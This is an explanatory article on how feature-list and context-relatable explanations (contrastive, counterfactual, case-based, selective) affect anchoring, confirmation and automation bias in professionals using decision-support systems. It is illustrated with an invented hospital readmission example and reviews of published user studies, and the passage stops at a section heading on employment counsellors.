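# Context-relatable explanations and bias in professional judgement

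## Explanations, reviewers and how bias is measured

Doctors, employment counsellors and judges increasingly work with decision-support systems, software that processes the record of a case and returns a recommendation, often as a score. The reviewer is the person who judges the case and is responsible for the decision. Many systems also explain the recommendation, in the hope that a reviewer who can see what produced it will notice when it is wrong.

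A feature list ranks the inputs that most affected a system's output but does not relate them to anything else in the case. A context-relatable explanation ties the output to the particular case through contrast, the vocabulary of the profession, comparable cases or evidence the reviewer can check. This is a working definition, since the literature has no settled term. Context-relatable explanations include contrastive explanations, which explain why the system gave one answer rather than a specific alternative, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for it to give another answer.

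Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether either sort of explanation leads to better decisions, partly because of how researchers measure the effects. The term "bias" covers several different failings in these studies, and researchers often treat a change in how far people follow advice as a change in how well they judge.

### How a feature list comes about

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a common way to produce a feature list. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the prediction and a baseline as the payoff. The baseline is the model's average prediction, the figure one would give knowing nothing about the case.

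In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to estimate patients' risk of readmission within thirty days of discharge, and the baseline is 0.15. One patient has several earlier admissions and a rise in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The expected prediction is 0.25 with only the earlier admissions known, 0.20 with only the creatinine known, and 0.43 with both. Together the two inputs add 0.28 to the baseline, although separately they add only 0.10 and 0.05. The credit for each therefore depends on which one enters first, and SHAP averages over the possible orders.

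| Order of entry | Credit to earlier admissions | Credit to creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, then creatinine | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 | 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18 |
| Creatinine, then admissions | 0.43 − 0.20 = 0.23 | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.165 | 0.115 |

The two values add up to 0.28, the difference between 0.15 and 0.43. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have this property and also meet two other conditions. The first is that a missing input gets no credit, and the second is that an input never loses credit when the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, since even ten can enter in 3,628,800 orders. Software therefore estimates the values, often by assuming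 that the inputs are independent of one another, though earlier admissions and poor kidney function may well be related.

The doctor on the ward sees a score of 0.43 and two lines under it: earlier admissions +0.165, creatinine +0.115. This is a correct account of the model, but it leaves out a fair amount. Of the combined 0.28, 0.13 comes from the two inputs acting together, and the list doesn't show that half of this is included in each figure. The contributions are measured from the model's average prediction, which may not be the comparison the doctor has in mind if she expected, say, 0.20 for this patient. The two lines also don't show whether the creatinine reading is still valid.

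Lundberg and Lee open their paper by claiming that correctly interpreting a model's output creates appropriate trust. This claim is about readers, so the uniqueness theorem has no bearing on it. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) caution in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* that a decision-maker who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it, and that in many cases the opposite is true.

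### Three biases behind one wrong decision

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that pushes people in a predictable direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many cases. Three biases matter most when a reviewer works with advice.

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, answer or impression on a later judgement, beyond what it justifies as evidence. In the classic demonstration, psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. All of the difference counts as bias because the wheel gave no information about the United Nations.

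Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that the selectivity is usually unwitting, which sets it apart from the work of an attorney who builds a case on purpose. He also describes a form of it that requires no stake in the outcome at all. People ask how well an observation fits their hypothesis and forget to ask how well it fits the alternative. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who return to hospital had complained of fatigue. A doctor who expects a return may count fatigue as support. If 75 of 100 patients who stay away had complained of it too, the ratio is about 1.07, and fatigue moves a risk of 15% to about 16%. Had only 20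 of 100 complained, the ratio would be 4 and the risk would rise to about 41%. (These figures are invented as well.)

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without paying enough attention to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and in a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation.

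In an extended version of the earlier example, the patient with the score of 0.43 is on a ward that has a few places in an intensive follow-up programme. The ward gives them to patients whose risk the doctor puts above 30%. The patient's creatinine rose because of dehydration, and a later laboratory result, one click away, is normal. The risk on all the evidence is about 20%, but the doctor gives the patient a place anyway.

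The hospital's records show the same entry whichever of three biases was involved. She may have read the later result but started from 43 and adjusted down to 35, which is anchoring. She may have taken the creatinine line as a sign of kidney disease, searched the notes for supporting evidence, and dismissed the normal result as a laboratory error, which is confirmation bias. Or she may never have opened the later result because the score seemed to account for it already, which is automation bias.

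Separating anchoring from confirmation bias takes an experiment designed for the purpose. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue this in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, using an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient swayed physicians. Martínez and Martínez accept the effect but question the explanation for it. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues had not recorded what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion, so the suggestion could have shifted a first estimate (anchoring) or set off a one-sided search for evidence (confirmation bias).

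Their remedy begins with a baseline judgement. They would then vary whether the cue is neutral ("you are the 47th patient today") or points to a disease, and whether physicians write down their hypotheses before or after it. A further group would get no cue. A neutral cue can affect a judgement only by anchoring it, and it suits some tasks better than others. The number 47 could plausibly raise an estimate of risk given as a percentage, but it is hard to say which disease it would favour.

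They would also trace the steps between cue and conclusion. A physician who orders only tests that could support the suggested disease, and none that could rule it out, shows confirmation bias that would not be visible in the final diagnosis.

Researchers also use tracing to identify automation bias. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had participants supervise a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. The readings that would confirm or refute a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and two to four readings were enough to check most faults. The researchers could therefore tell from the log whether participants who followed the aid had looked at the readings first. In earlier studies of this kind that they review, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong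 diagnosis, and most of the errors came from people who had not checked it properly.

Their results suggest that some participants also made this error after seeing the contradictory readings and discounting them, and others after opening the readings without taking them in. The participants in the first of their two experiments were engineering students new to the task, so the rates may not apply to professionals. The pattern does recur in medicine, however. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites the same link between less checking and more commission errors, and also the finding that some people open the decisive information and still miss it. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Most hospital wards would meet that condition.

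The three terms describe different kinds of things, which causes some confusion in the literature. Anchoring and confirmation bias are processes in the reviewer's reasoning, while automation bias is a result, undue acceptance of a machine's output, that either process could produce. Some researchers therefore treat anchoring on a system's advice as a facet of automation bias. To show that it matters whether the advice comes from a machine, an experimenter would have to present the same 43% to half the reviewers as a colleague's estimate and compare the two groups.

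Asking for a baseline judgement, which is meant to expose one bias, can also create another. Nickerson reports that people who have taken a position tend to defend it, even if they treated the evidence fairly until then. A doctor who has just written down 20% may resist a sound score of 43% only because they have already committed to their own estimate.

The distinctions matter in practice because the remedies differ. Martínez and Martínez suggest countering anchoring by delaying the final decision or using another reference point, and countering confirmation bias by deliberately searching for contrary evidence. They add that a sound base rate can be a helpful anchor, because starting from it makes people take account of a figure they usually neglect. The 0.15 in the readmission example could serve that purpose if the model's average prediction matches the actual readmission rate. More reasons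 for the score would do little against confirmation bias and might strengthen it.

### A number, or an impression of the system

Anchoring has two meanings in research on advice from machines. The anchor can be the number itself, here the 43%, which shifts the reviewer's judgement of this one patient towards it. It can also be a first impression of the system, which affects how the reviewer treats every later score. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment on first impressions. Users who saw the system's strengths early made more errors by over-accepting its advice, while users who saw its weaknesses early relied more on themselves and underrated the system. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) examines the role of professional knowledge in such impressions. *To Err Is AI!* (2024)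 tested an exercise in debugging the system, found no support for the hypothesis that it would help, and cautions that showing people the system's weaknesses may anchor them into relying on it too little.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Each suggested category was an anchor, but it also came from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The study doesn't show how much of the drop was due to that opening run, which would be more useful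 to know than the size of the drop for anyone deciding how to introduce a system to new staff.

### Measuring reliance

Where the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves. Reliance is how far the reviewer's final judgement follows the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists who estimated tumour cells with and without a system's prediction, use this formula:

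reliance = |final − unaided| / (|final − advice| + |final − unaided|)

A reviewer who estimates 20 unaided, receives advice of 40 and settles on 30 has moved 10 toward the advice and remains 10 away from it. Reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

An older measure, the weight of advice, divides the change in the reviewer's estimate by the original gap and keeps the signs: (final − unaided) / (advice − unaided). For this reviewer it also gives 0.5. It can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which makes averages awkward, and researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1. The reliance formula always stays between 0 and 1, but as Rosbach and colleagues point out, it loses the direction of the change and does not show when a reviewer overshoots the advice. The two measures compare as follows for an unaided estimate of 20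 and advice of 40.

| Final estimate | What the reviewer did | Reliance | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Moved away from the advice | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 25 | Moved a quarter of the way | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | Moved half of the way | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 35 | Moved three quarters of the way | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50 | Went past the advice | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A reviewer who moves away from the advice can thus get the same reliance score as one who moves slightly towards it. Ordinary inconsistency also raises the score. Someone who never looks at the advice and happens to answer 24 the second time scores 0.2, and if the advice exactly matched the first estimate, any change to that estimate scores 0.5.

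The larger difficulty is that even a correctly measured reliance of 0.5 does not show whether the doctor is biased, because advice is evidence and she may be right to move towards it. Suppose she and the model are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated and lean to neither side. The average of their estimates is then typically off by only about 7, and she should move halfway towards the model's estimate. If the model's errors are half the size of hers, she should move four fifths of the way, and if they are twice the size, one fifth. A reliance of 0.5 could therefore be too low, too high or exactly right, depending on how accurate the doctor and the model are, which the formula leaves out. When both draw on the same chart, they will share some mistakes, and averaging will reduce the error less.

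Rosbach and colleagues cite the same benchmark, a shift of roughly 50% towards well-intentioned, independent advice, and research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average. By that standard, people usually give advice too little weight. If anchoring means a shift larger than the evidence warrants, a researcher can identify it only with a number known to be worthless, like the one on the wheel, or a good idea of how accurate the adviser is.

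### Less reliance and better judgement

Many professional decisions are a choice between two answers, so the reviewer either accepts or rejects the advice. Researchers then often report over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and treat a fall in that share as success. A second invented example shows why this figure is misleading on its own. The example uses counts, partly because Kliegr and colleagues report that people make fewer errors with counts such as "80 out of 100" than with percentages.

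A system advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. Each case has two possible answers, so rejecting the advice leads to the right answer if the advice was wrong and to the wrong answer if it was right. Without an explanation, reviewers accept 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. One explanation makes them warier of all advice, and they accept 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. Another explanation reduces their acceptance of wrong advice to 40% and leaves their acceptance of right advice at 90%.

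| Condition | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Advice accepted overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Explanation that breeds general wariness | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Explanation that exposes wrong advice | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |

General wariness reduces over-reliance from 70% to 50%, which a paper could report as a reduction in automation bias. But reviewers also follow right advice less often, by the same 20 percentage points. They lose 16 correct answers in the 80 cases where the advice is right and recover 4 in the 20 cases where it is wrong, a net loss of 12. General wariness improves accuracy only when a system is wrong more often than right, and few organisations would keep such a system.

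Reviewers without an explanation do slightly worse than if they had accepted all the advice, which would score 80. To score above 80, a reviewer has to correct more errors than she introduces. When the advice is right four times out of five, this means rejecting wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice. Without an explanation, reviewers reject 30% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, a ratio of 3. General wariness changes these rates to 50% and 30%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.7. The explanation that exposes wrong advice changes them to 60% and 10%, which raises it to 6. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to the reviewer's doubts. A doubt that arises almost as readily over good advice as over bad is only weak evidence that the advice is wrong. Where a case has more than two possible answers, the ratio must be higher still, because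 a reviewer who rejects wrong advice may replace it with another mistake.

An explanation therefore helps only if the reader can use it to tell right advice from wrong. On the ward, the line "creatinine +0.115" is the same for a patient whose kidneys are failing and for one who had been dehydrated, so at most it can prompt the doctor to open the later result.

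## What ties an explanation to the case at hand

Researchers have proposed several additions that would connect a line such as "creatinine +0.115" to the doctor's patient. An explanation could contrast the model's answer with the one she expected, give a counterfactual, use the concepts of her profession, compare the patient with known cases, select what matters to her, and provide evidence she can check. These can be added to the readmission example one at a time.

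### Why this answer and not another

*Why this and not that?* (2025) uses formal logic to define contrastive explanations, which answer the question "Why P, but not Q?" P is the fact and Q is the foil, the answer that the person asking expected or had in mind. The foil determines what belongs in the explanation. If someone asks why one animal is a cat and another a dog, replying that the cat can't fly doesn't help, because the dog can't either.

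The doctor expected a risk below 30%, the ward's threshold for the follow-up programme, so she wants to know why the model puts this patient above the threshold rather than below it. The model predicts a risk of 25% from the earlier admissions alone, 20% from the creatinine alone and 43% from both, so only the combination takes the patient over the threshold. The feature list doesn't show this, because SHAP splits the joint effect between the two features.

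Contrastive explanations also tend to be short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes tests on software agents that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than the full ones, and were associated with higher trust, better understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. However, participants rated their own understanding, and higher trust is only an improvement if the system is trustworthy. In some scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident in the system than people who got a full one.

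A contrastive explanation doesn't help if it uses the wrong foil. Another doctor might have expected 60% because she knows that the patient lives alone and forgets his tablets. Explaining why the score is not below 30% would be useless to her. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* suggests letting users specify the foil themselves. A system can also try to predict the reviewer's answer, which requires a model of the reviewer.

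### What would have changed the answer

A contrast may give only the reasons for one answer over another. A counterfactual goes further by giving the output that would follow if a particular input had a different value. Here, the natural counterfactual to ask for is the risk if creatinine were at its baseline value.

When the hospital reruns the model with creatinine at its baseline value, the score falls from 0.43 to 0.25. The drop of 0.18 consists of the 0.05 that creatinine adds alone and the full joint effect of 0.13. Subtracting the creatinine line in the feature list from the score gives 0.43 − 0.115 = 0.315, which is too high because SHAP credited only half of the joint effect to creatinine. The other half, 0.065, is in the line for earlier admissions.

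The error matters on this ward because 0.315 is above the 30% threshold and 0.25 is below it. A doctor who did the subtraction would conclude that the patient qualifies even with healthy kidneys. (The example assumes that a baseline reading has the same effect as not knowing the creatinine at all. In a real model the two can differ, so the software should enter an actual reading and run the model again.)

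Even a correctly computed counterfactual describes the model, not the patient's body. The figure of 0.25 is the model's prediction for a patient with the same history and a baseline reading. Lowering the creatinine with a drip would not necessarily reduce the risk by 18 points.

A counterfactual can also be true but useless. Without the earlier admissions the risk would be 0.20, but nobody can undo them. Much of the literature on counterfactuals concerns people who want a different outcome, such as rejected loan applicants, and so favours inputs they can change. A counterfactual is more useful to a reviewer if it changes an input that may be wrong or out of date. The creatinine value could be either, while the hospital's record of its own admissions is probably accurate.

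### The profession's own concepts

*Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*, a review, concludes that the output of SHAP and similar methods rarely matches how oncologists reason. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, finds the same problem among experts more widely, including physicians and social workers. In her account, a new system often disrupts how experts work and makes it harder for them to use their knowledge. They reject its explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task or field, and end up either relying too heavily on the system or refusing to use it.

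Plainer wording helps when readers complain that an explanation is too technical, but not when they complain that it is irrelevant. Simkute proposes fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, the risk involved and the time available. She bases this design proposal on earlier research and workshops with interface designers, so experiments would still have to test how it affects decisions.

Radiologists read magnetic resonance scans of the prostate with PI-RADS, a standard scheme that relies on different types of image for different parts of the gland. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that a model's reasoning would have to match theirs, using T2-weighted images for the transition zone and diffusion-weighted images for the peripheral zone. A heat map that only marks a spot on the gland doesn't show which type of image the model relied on, which a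 radiologist would want to know first.

On the ward, the equivalent is to replace "creatinine +0.115" with "kidney function worse than usual". The doctor can immediately connect this with possible causes, such as dehydration, a new drug or kidney disease. But the translation can add something the model never computed. If the software turned the raised reading into "acute kidney injury", the doctor would see a diagnosis that nobody had made and that would be wrong for this patient.

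### Comparison with known cases

Past cases show what a score has meant in practice. Suppose the hospital's records contain 40 patients with several earlier admissions and a similar rise in creatinine, and 17 of them returned within thirty days. Of another 40 with similar histories whose creatinine had settled before discharge, 10 returned. (These counts are invented too.) The doctor can now work out whether her patient belongs to the first group or the second.

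The comparison is useful only if the software measures similarity well. If it matches patients on the model's inputs, it will miss any relevant factors those inputs leave out. Most of the first 40 patients may have had chronic kidney disease, in which case they are a poor comparison for a man who had not drunk enough.

The choice of examples also matters. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) describes a study by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people used a sketch-recognition program. Typical examples of the intended object helped users understand the program and raised their opinion of its ability. Comparisons with similar drawings of other things revealed its limitations. A reviewer who has to catch errors may need the comparisons more, although users are likely to prefer the typical examples.

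### A selection for this reviewer

The readmission example has two inputs, but a working model may have dozens, and the reader can't consider them all. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from how people explain things to one another. A fatal car crash can have a few dozen causes, but someone explaining it will mention the unexpected lane change and not the ordinary speed. Lai and colleagues distinguish three grounds for selection: relevance (what the reader considers important to the task), abnormality (what would surprise the reader) and changeability (what someone could change).

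Lai and colleagues tested selection by relevance on film reviews. A language model classified each review as positive or negative, and the interface highlighted the ten words that had contributed most. They had trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. A second, much simpler model learned from people's choices which words they considered relevant, and the interface greyed out the other highlighted words.

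In the first study, with 118 people recruited online, participants in the selective conditions made these choices themselves. They rated the system as more useful than a control group did, but selection had no significant effect on accuracy or on acceptance of wrong advice. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, two of which accounted for a large share of the mistakes. The second study, with 161 people, reused the earlier participants' choices. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and acceptance of wrong advice fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the original 20 reviews, there was again no gain.

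Half of the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so the published figures are enough to calculate how often they accepted right advice. They accepted about 94% of it without selection and 95% with it, so selection did more than make them warier. The benefit would be smaller in normal use, because the model is right about 85% of the time. If people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the study, correct decisions would rise by about 3 percentage points instead of 7.

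The greying out probably helped because, when the model was wrong, it raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. This benefit depends on readers knowing which words should count, as most people do with a film review. Greying out could do harm if the strangest input is the most revealing. Suppose the readmission model had used the patient's bed number. A filter trained on doctors' opinions would grey it out as irrelevant, and the doctor would lose her best reason to distrust the score. Lai and colleagues recommend selecting inputs by abnormality rather than relevance to find a model's errors, and they warn that hiding inputs makes an explanation less faithful to the model.

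Relevance also depends on the reader. For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel concludes that an explanation must be technically accurate, but that its adequacy depends mainly on the recipient's context and what they intend to do with it.

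The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has turned a similar idea into guidance for organisations. *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that should shape an explanation: the domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. The ICO drew them largely from research with members of the public, and the advice is mainly about people subject to a decision. When a decision is urgent, for example, the ICO suggests giving priority to explaining the consequences and the safety of the system. That would suit a patient better than a doctor, who has to judge whether the score is right.

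The guidance is less useful to the professional who uses the system. The ICO asks for explanations deep enough to support evidence-based reasoning that takes account of the context and the model's limitations, but doesn't specify how deep that is. It also describes biological data as relatively fixed, giving a diagnosis from genetic data as its example. That description has to be applied carefully on a ward, where a creatinine reading can be out of date within two days.

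Members of the same profession also differ in how they respond to explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a study of clinicians who estimated gestational age, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations had no significant overall effect on reliance or self-reported trust. Clinicians who found them helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, while the other clinicians' confidence changed little, a difference that would not show in an average over the whole group.

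Selection changes the order of the lines in the explanation for the doctor on the ward. She already knows about the earlier admissions, which are in the notes, but she is less likely to know which creatinine reading the model used. The explanation should therefore list the reading above the admissions, even though the reading contributed less.

### Evidence the reviewer can check

None of the additions so far shows that the creatinine reading is out of date. To show this, the explanation has to include the fact that the score uses Monday's reading and point to the later one in the record, from Wednesday. The model can't supply this information because it received only a number, so the software around it has to search the record for newer results.

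Linked evidence helps a reviewer check advice only when it would look different if the advice were wrong. A link to Monday's reading would let the doctor confirm that the creatinine was high on Monday, but not whether the advice was right. The reviewer also needs time to open the link and the knowledge to interpret what she finds.

Put together, the explanation could read as follows:

> This patient's risk of readmission within thirty days is 43%, above the programme's 30% threshold. Neither his earlier admissions nor his raised creatinine would put him above 30% alone, but together they do. With creatinine at baseline, the model gives 25%. The score uses Monday's creatinine, but a newer result from Wednesday is on file.

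The explanation leaves out past cases because here they would only repeat the counterfactual. Its last sentence lets the doctor find the error, and the counterfactual shows that checking is worth her time. If the model had still given 38% with a baseline reading, the later result could not have brought the score below the threshold. A patient with failing kidneys might get the same text, but his Wednesday result would still be high.

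### Contrast, counterfactuals and cues in one experiment

Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, built several of these properties into one system and compared their effects. They argue that existing contrastive explanations are hard to interpret because they compare examples or raw features, which mean little to readers. An explanation should relate an output to other concepts, hypotheticals and associations. If a system classifies a voice as sad, for instance, a listener may want to know why it wasn't classified as happy, how the same voice would sound if it were happy, and which familiar qualities, such as loudness, distinguish the two.

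They studied the recognition of emotion in speech because explanations of audio are especially hard to follow. The usual method is a heat map on a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time, which few people can read. Their design follows a theory of perception in which people select part of what reaches their senses, organise it into cues and then interpret the cues.

The system learned from 7,356 clips in which 24 actors read fixed sentences in eight emotions. It makes an initial prediction of the emotion and then produces three types of explanation.

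The first, contrastive saliency, marks the moments in the clip that point to the predicted emotion and not to another. The system starts with an ordinary saliency score, a measure of how much each moment contributed to an emotion, and discounts moments that also matter for the alternative:

contrastive saliency = saliency for the predicted emotion × (1 − saliency for the other emotion)

Suppose one word scores 0.8 for sad and 0.9 for happy. Its contrastive saliency is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, so it barely shows in the explanation. A word that scores 0.6 for sad and 0.1 for happy has a contrastive saliency of 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. The listener sees the result as a coloured bar aligned with the words.

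The second is a counterfactual voice, a version of the clip in which a generative network makes the same speaker say the same words with a different emotion. Unlike an ordinary example, it should differ from the original only in what matters for the emotion. However, a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips, compared with 12.5% by chance, so Zhang and Lim used real recordings of the same actor speaking the same sentence in other emotions in both user studies.

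The third explanation compares the two voices on six cues: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses. The system labels each cue higher, similar or lower. An angry voice, for example, is shriller, louder and slower than a happy one, with more pauses and a similar pitch. The system got 71.9% of these labels right.

In the first user study, 14 people thought aloud as they each judged three clips. Some did, without prompting, what the explanations were meant to help them do. One, for example, imagined how a neutral voice would sound and compared the clip with that. Many found the recordings intuitive, but one called the cues too abstract to use for comparison, and another mistook the coloured bar for a record of changes in tone. The recordings could also mislead people, as when one participant compared a sad clip with several of them and judged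 it neutral.

For the second study, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 14 who had not played any of the clips. Each participant saw one of five versions of the interface. After eight practice clips with the correct answers, they labelled 16 more with the explanation but without the system's prediction. They could spread their confidence over several emotions, and the main measure was how much confidence they placed on the correct emotion. Because they made many comparisons, Zhang and Lim required p < 0.005 for significance.

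| Explanation | Confidence in the correct emotion, compared with no explanation | Rated more helpful than no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive saliency | No improvement | Marginally (p = 0.0443) |
| Counterfactual recordings | Marginally higher (p = 0.0160) | Yes |
| Counterfactual recordings and cues | Higher (p = 0.0007) | Yes |
| All three | No improvement | Yes |

The counterfactual recordings helped, and they helped more when combined with the cues. The study compared each version with giving no explanation, so the evidence that the recordings and cues together helped is stronger than the evidence that adding the cues made a difference. Saliency did not help, and adding it to the recordings and cues cancelled their benefit, which Zhang and Lim suspect was due to information overload. Participants still rated the full set as helpful even though it did not improve their answers,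 so a survey of users would have been misleading.

This experiment tested understanding rather than bias. Zhang and Lim used only clips that the system had classified correctly and hid its prediction, so participants had no wrong advice to resist and no answer to anchor on. They hid the prediction because people in a pilot study had tended to copy it without studying the explanation, which is close to automation bias.

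The recordings may also have helped because a listener who hears the same actor say the same sentence in other emotions can pick the closest match and ignore how the model works, as one participant described doing. A doctor can't do this, since no file contains the same patient with a different prognosis. Zhang and Lim also note that their result conflicts with an earlier one by Wang and colleagues, who found feature attributions more useful than counterfactuals. They suggest that the type of data could explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues used structured data. Hospital records of admissions and laboratory values are also structured, so the speech result may not apply in hospitals.

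### Relatable, familiar and detailed

An explanation is relatable if it connects the output to facts about the case, familiar if it resembles what the reader already thinks, and detailed if it contains a lot of information. These qualities are easy to confuse because they often occur together. "Frequent admissions and poor kidneys, a typical high-risk patient" is familiar to any doctor, but it would fit hundreds of patients. A list of forty inputs to three decimal places is detailed but no easier to connect to the patient being treated. "A later result is on file" is neither familiar nor detailed, but it is relatable because it gives a fact about this patient's case, and it is the only one of the three that could change the decision.

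Clinicians often ask for familiar explanations. Seven participants in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, wanted explanations that fit their mental model, and one senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four mentioned plausible explanations that could reinforce or challenge their view. A familiar explanation saves effort when the system is right, but if the system and the doctor make the same mistake, it gives her another reason not to look further. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for a related problem, in which a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice can create unwarranted trust.

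The value of detail is also uncertain. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who tried simulated cancer-staging tools with explanations of increasing depth. They said that any of the explanations would make them more likely to adopt a tool. They associated deeper explanations with more support for the decision, but many felt that the benefit didn't justify the effort of interpreting them, and some asked for a setting to control the depth.

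Rezaeian and colleagues measured how clinicians responded to additional detail. Seventeen radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 people in other roles related to breast cancer, such as surgeons, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten images to a round. In the first round they worked alone. In the second they saw the system's classification. Later rounds added, in turn, a probability for each class, the location of the tumour, and areas of high and low confidence within that location.

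Clinicians were more accurate with the system than without it. Their accuracy was about 74% with the bare classification and did not change significantly when the system also showed the probabilities. Compared with the bare classification, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with the tumour location and 6.8 points lower with the confidence areas. Only the fullest version slowed the clinicians significantly, and they also found it harder to understand. Trust did not change significantly between the versions.

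The fall in accuracy is large enough to matter, but the study's design can't establish the cause. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so the most detailed explanations came when participants were most tired. The scoring is also indirect. If a clinician rated her agreement with the system above neutral, the researchers counted the system's answer as hers. Only clinicians who disagreed gave their own diagnosis. The system was 81% accurate in testing. If the images were typical, clinicians would have been more accurate in every round if they had accepted all of the system's suggestions.

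A companion paper on the same experiment gives little support to Rezaeian and colleagues' suggestion that fuller explanations increase cognitive load. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found no significant change in how mentally demanding the clinicians considered the task. Stress rose significantly when the tumour location first appeared, but not in the fullest version. They also report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the system showed a confidence of 90% or more, and attribute this to over-reliance. But agreement with the system did not rise significantly at that level of confidence, so over-reliance is not an obvious explanation.

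The tumour location is the hardest part of the result to interpret because it is tied to the case. A radiologist can look at that place in the image and check whether anything suspicious is there. But the location gives no reason for calling the tumour benign rather than malignant, and the clinicians still had to decide which it was.

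## Employment counsellors shown the main reasons for a risk score

An explanation that matches what a reviewer already thinks could make her more confident, whether or not the advice is right. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, looked for this effect among counsellors doing their ordinary work at a public employment agency in a European country.

Almost everyone in that country who loses a job registers with the agency, because unemployment benefit depends on it. At registration, a counsellor rates the person's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for twelve months or more) as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres did this with the help of a machine-learning model that used 95 features, 89 about the candidate and six about the job centre.

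At three of the centres, the 77 counsellors in the control group saw the model's rating without an explanation. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by their SHAP values. For a high rating these were the six that raised the risk most, for a low rating the six that lowered it most, and for a medium rating three of each. All the counsellors then kept the rating or replaced it with their own, and stated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. Internal rules also required them to look at the rating from an older model.

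### Inferring what counsellors believed

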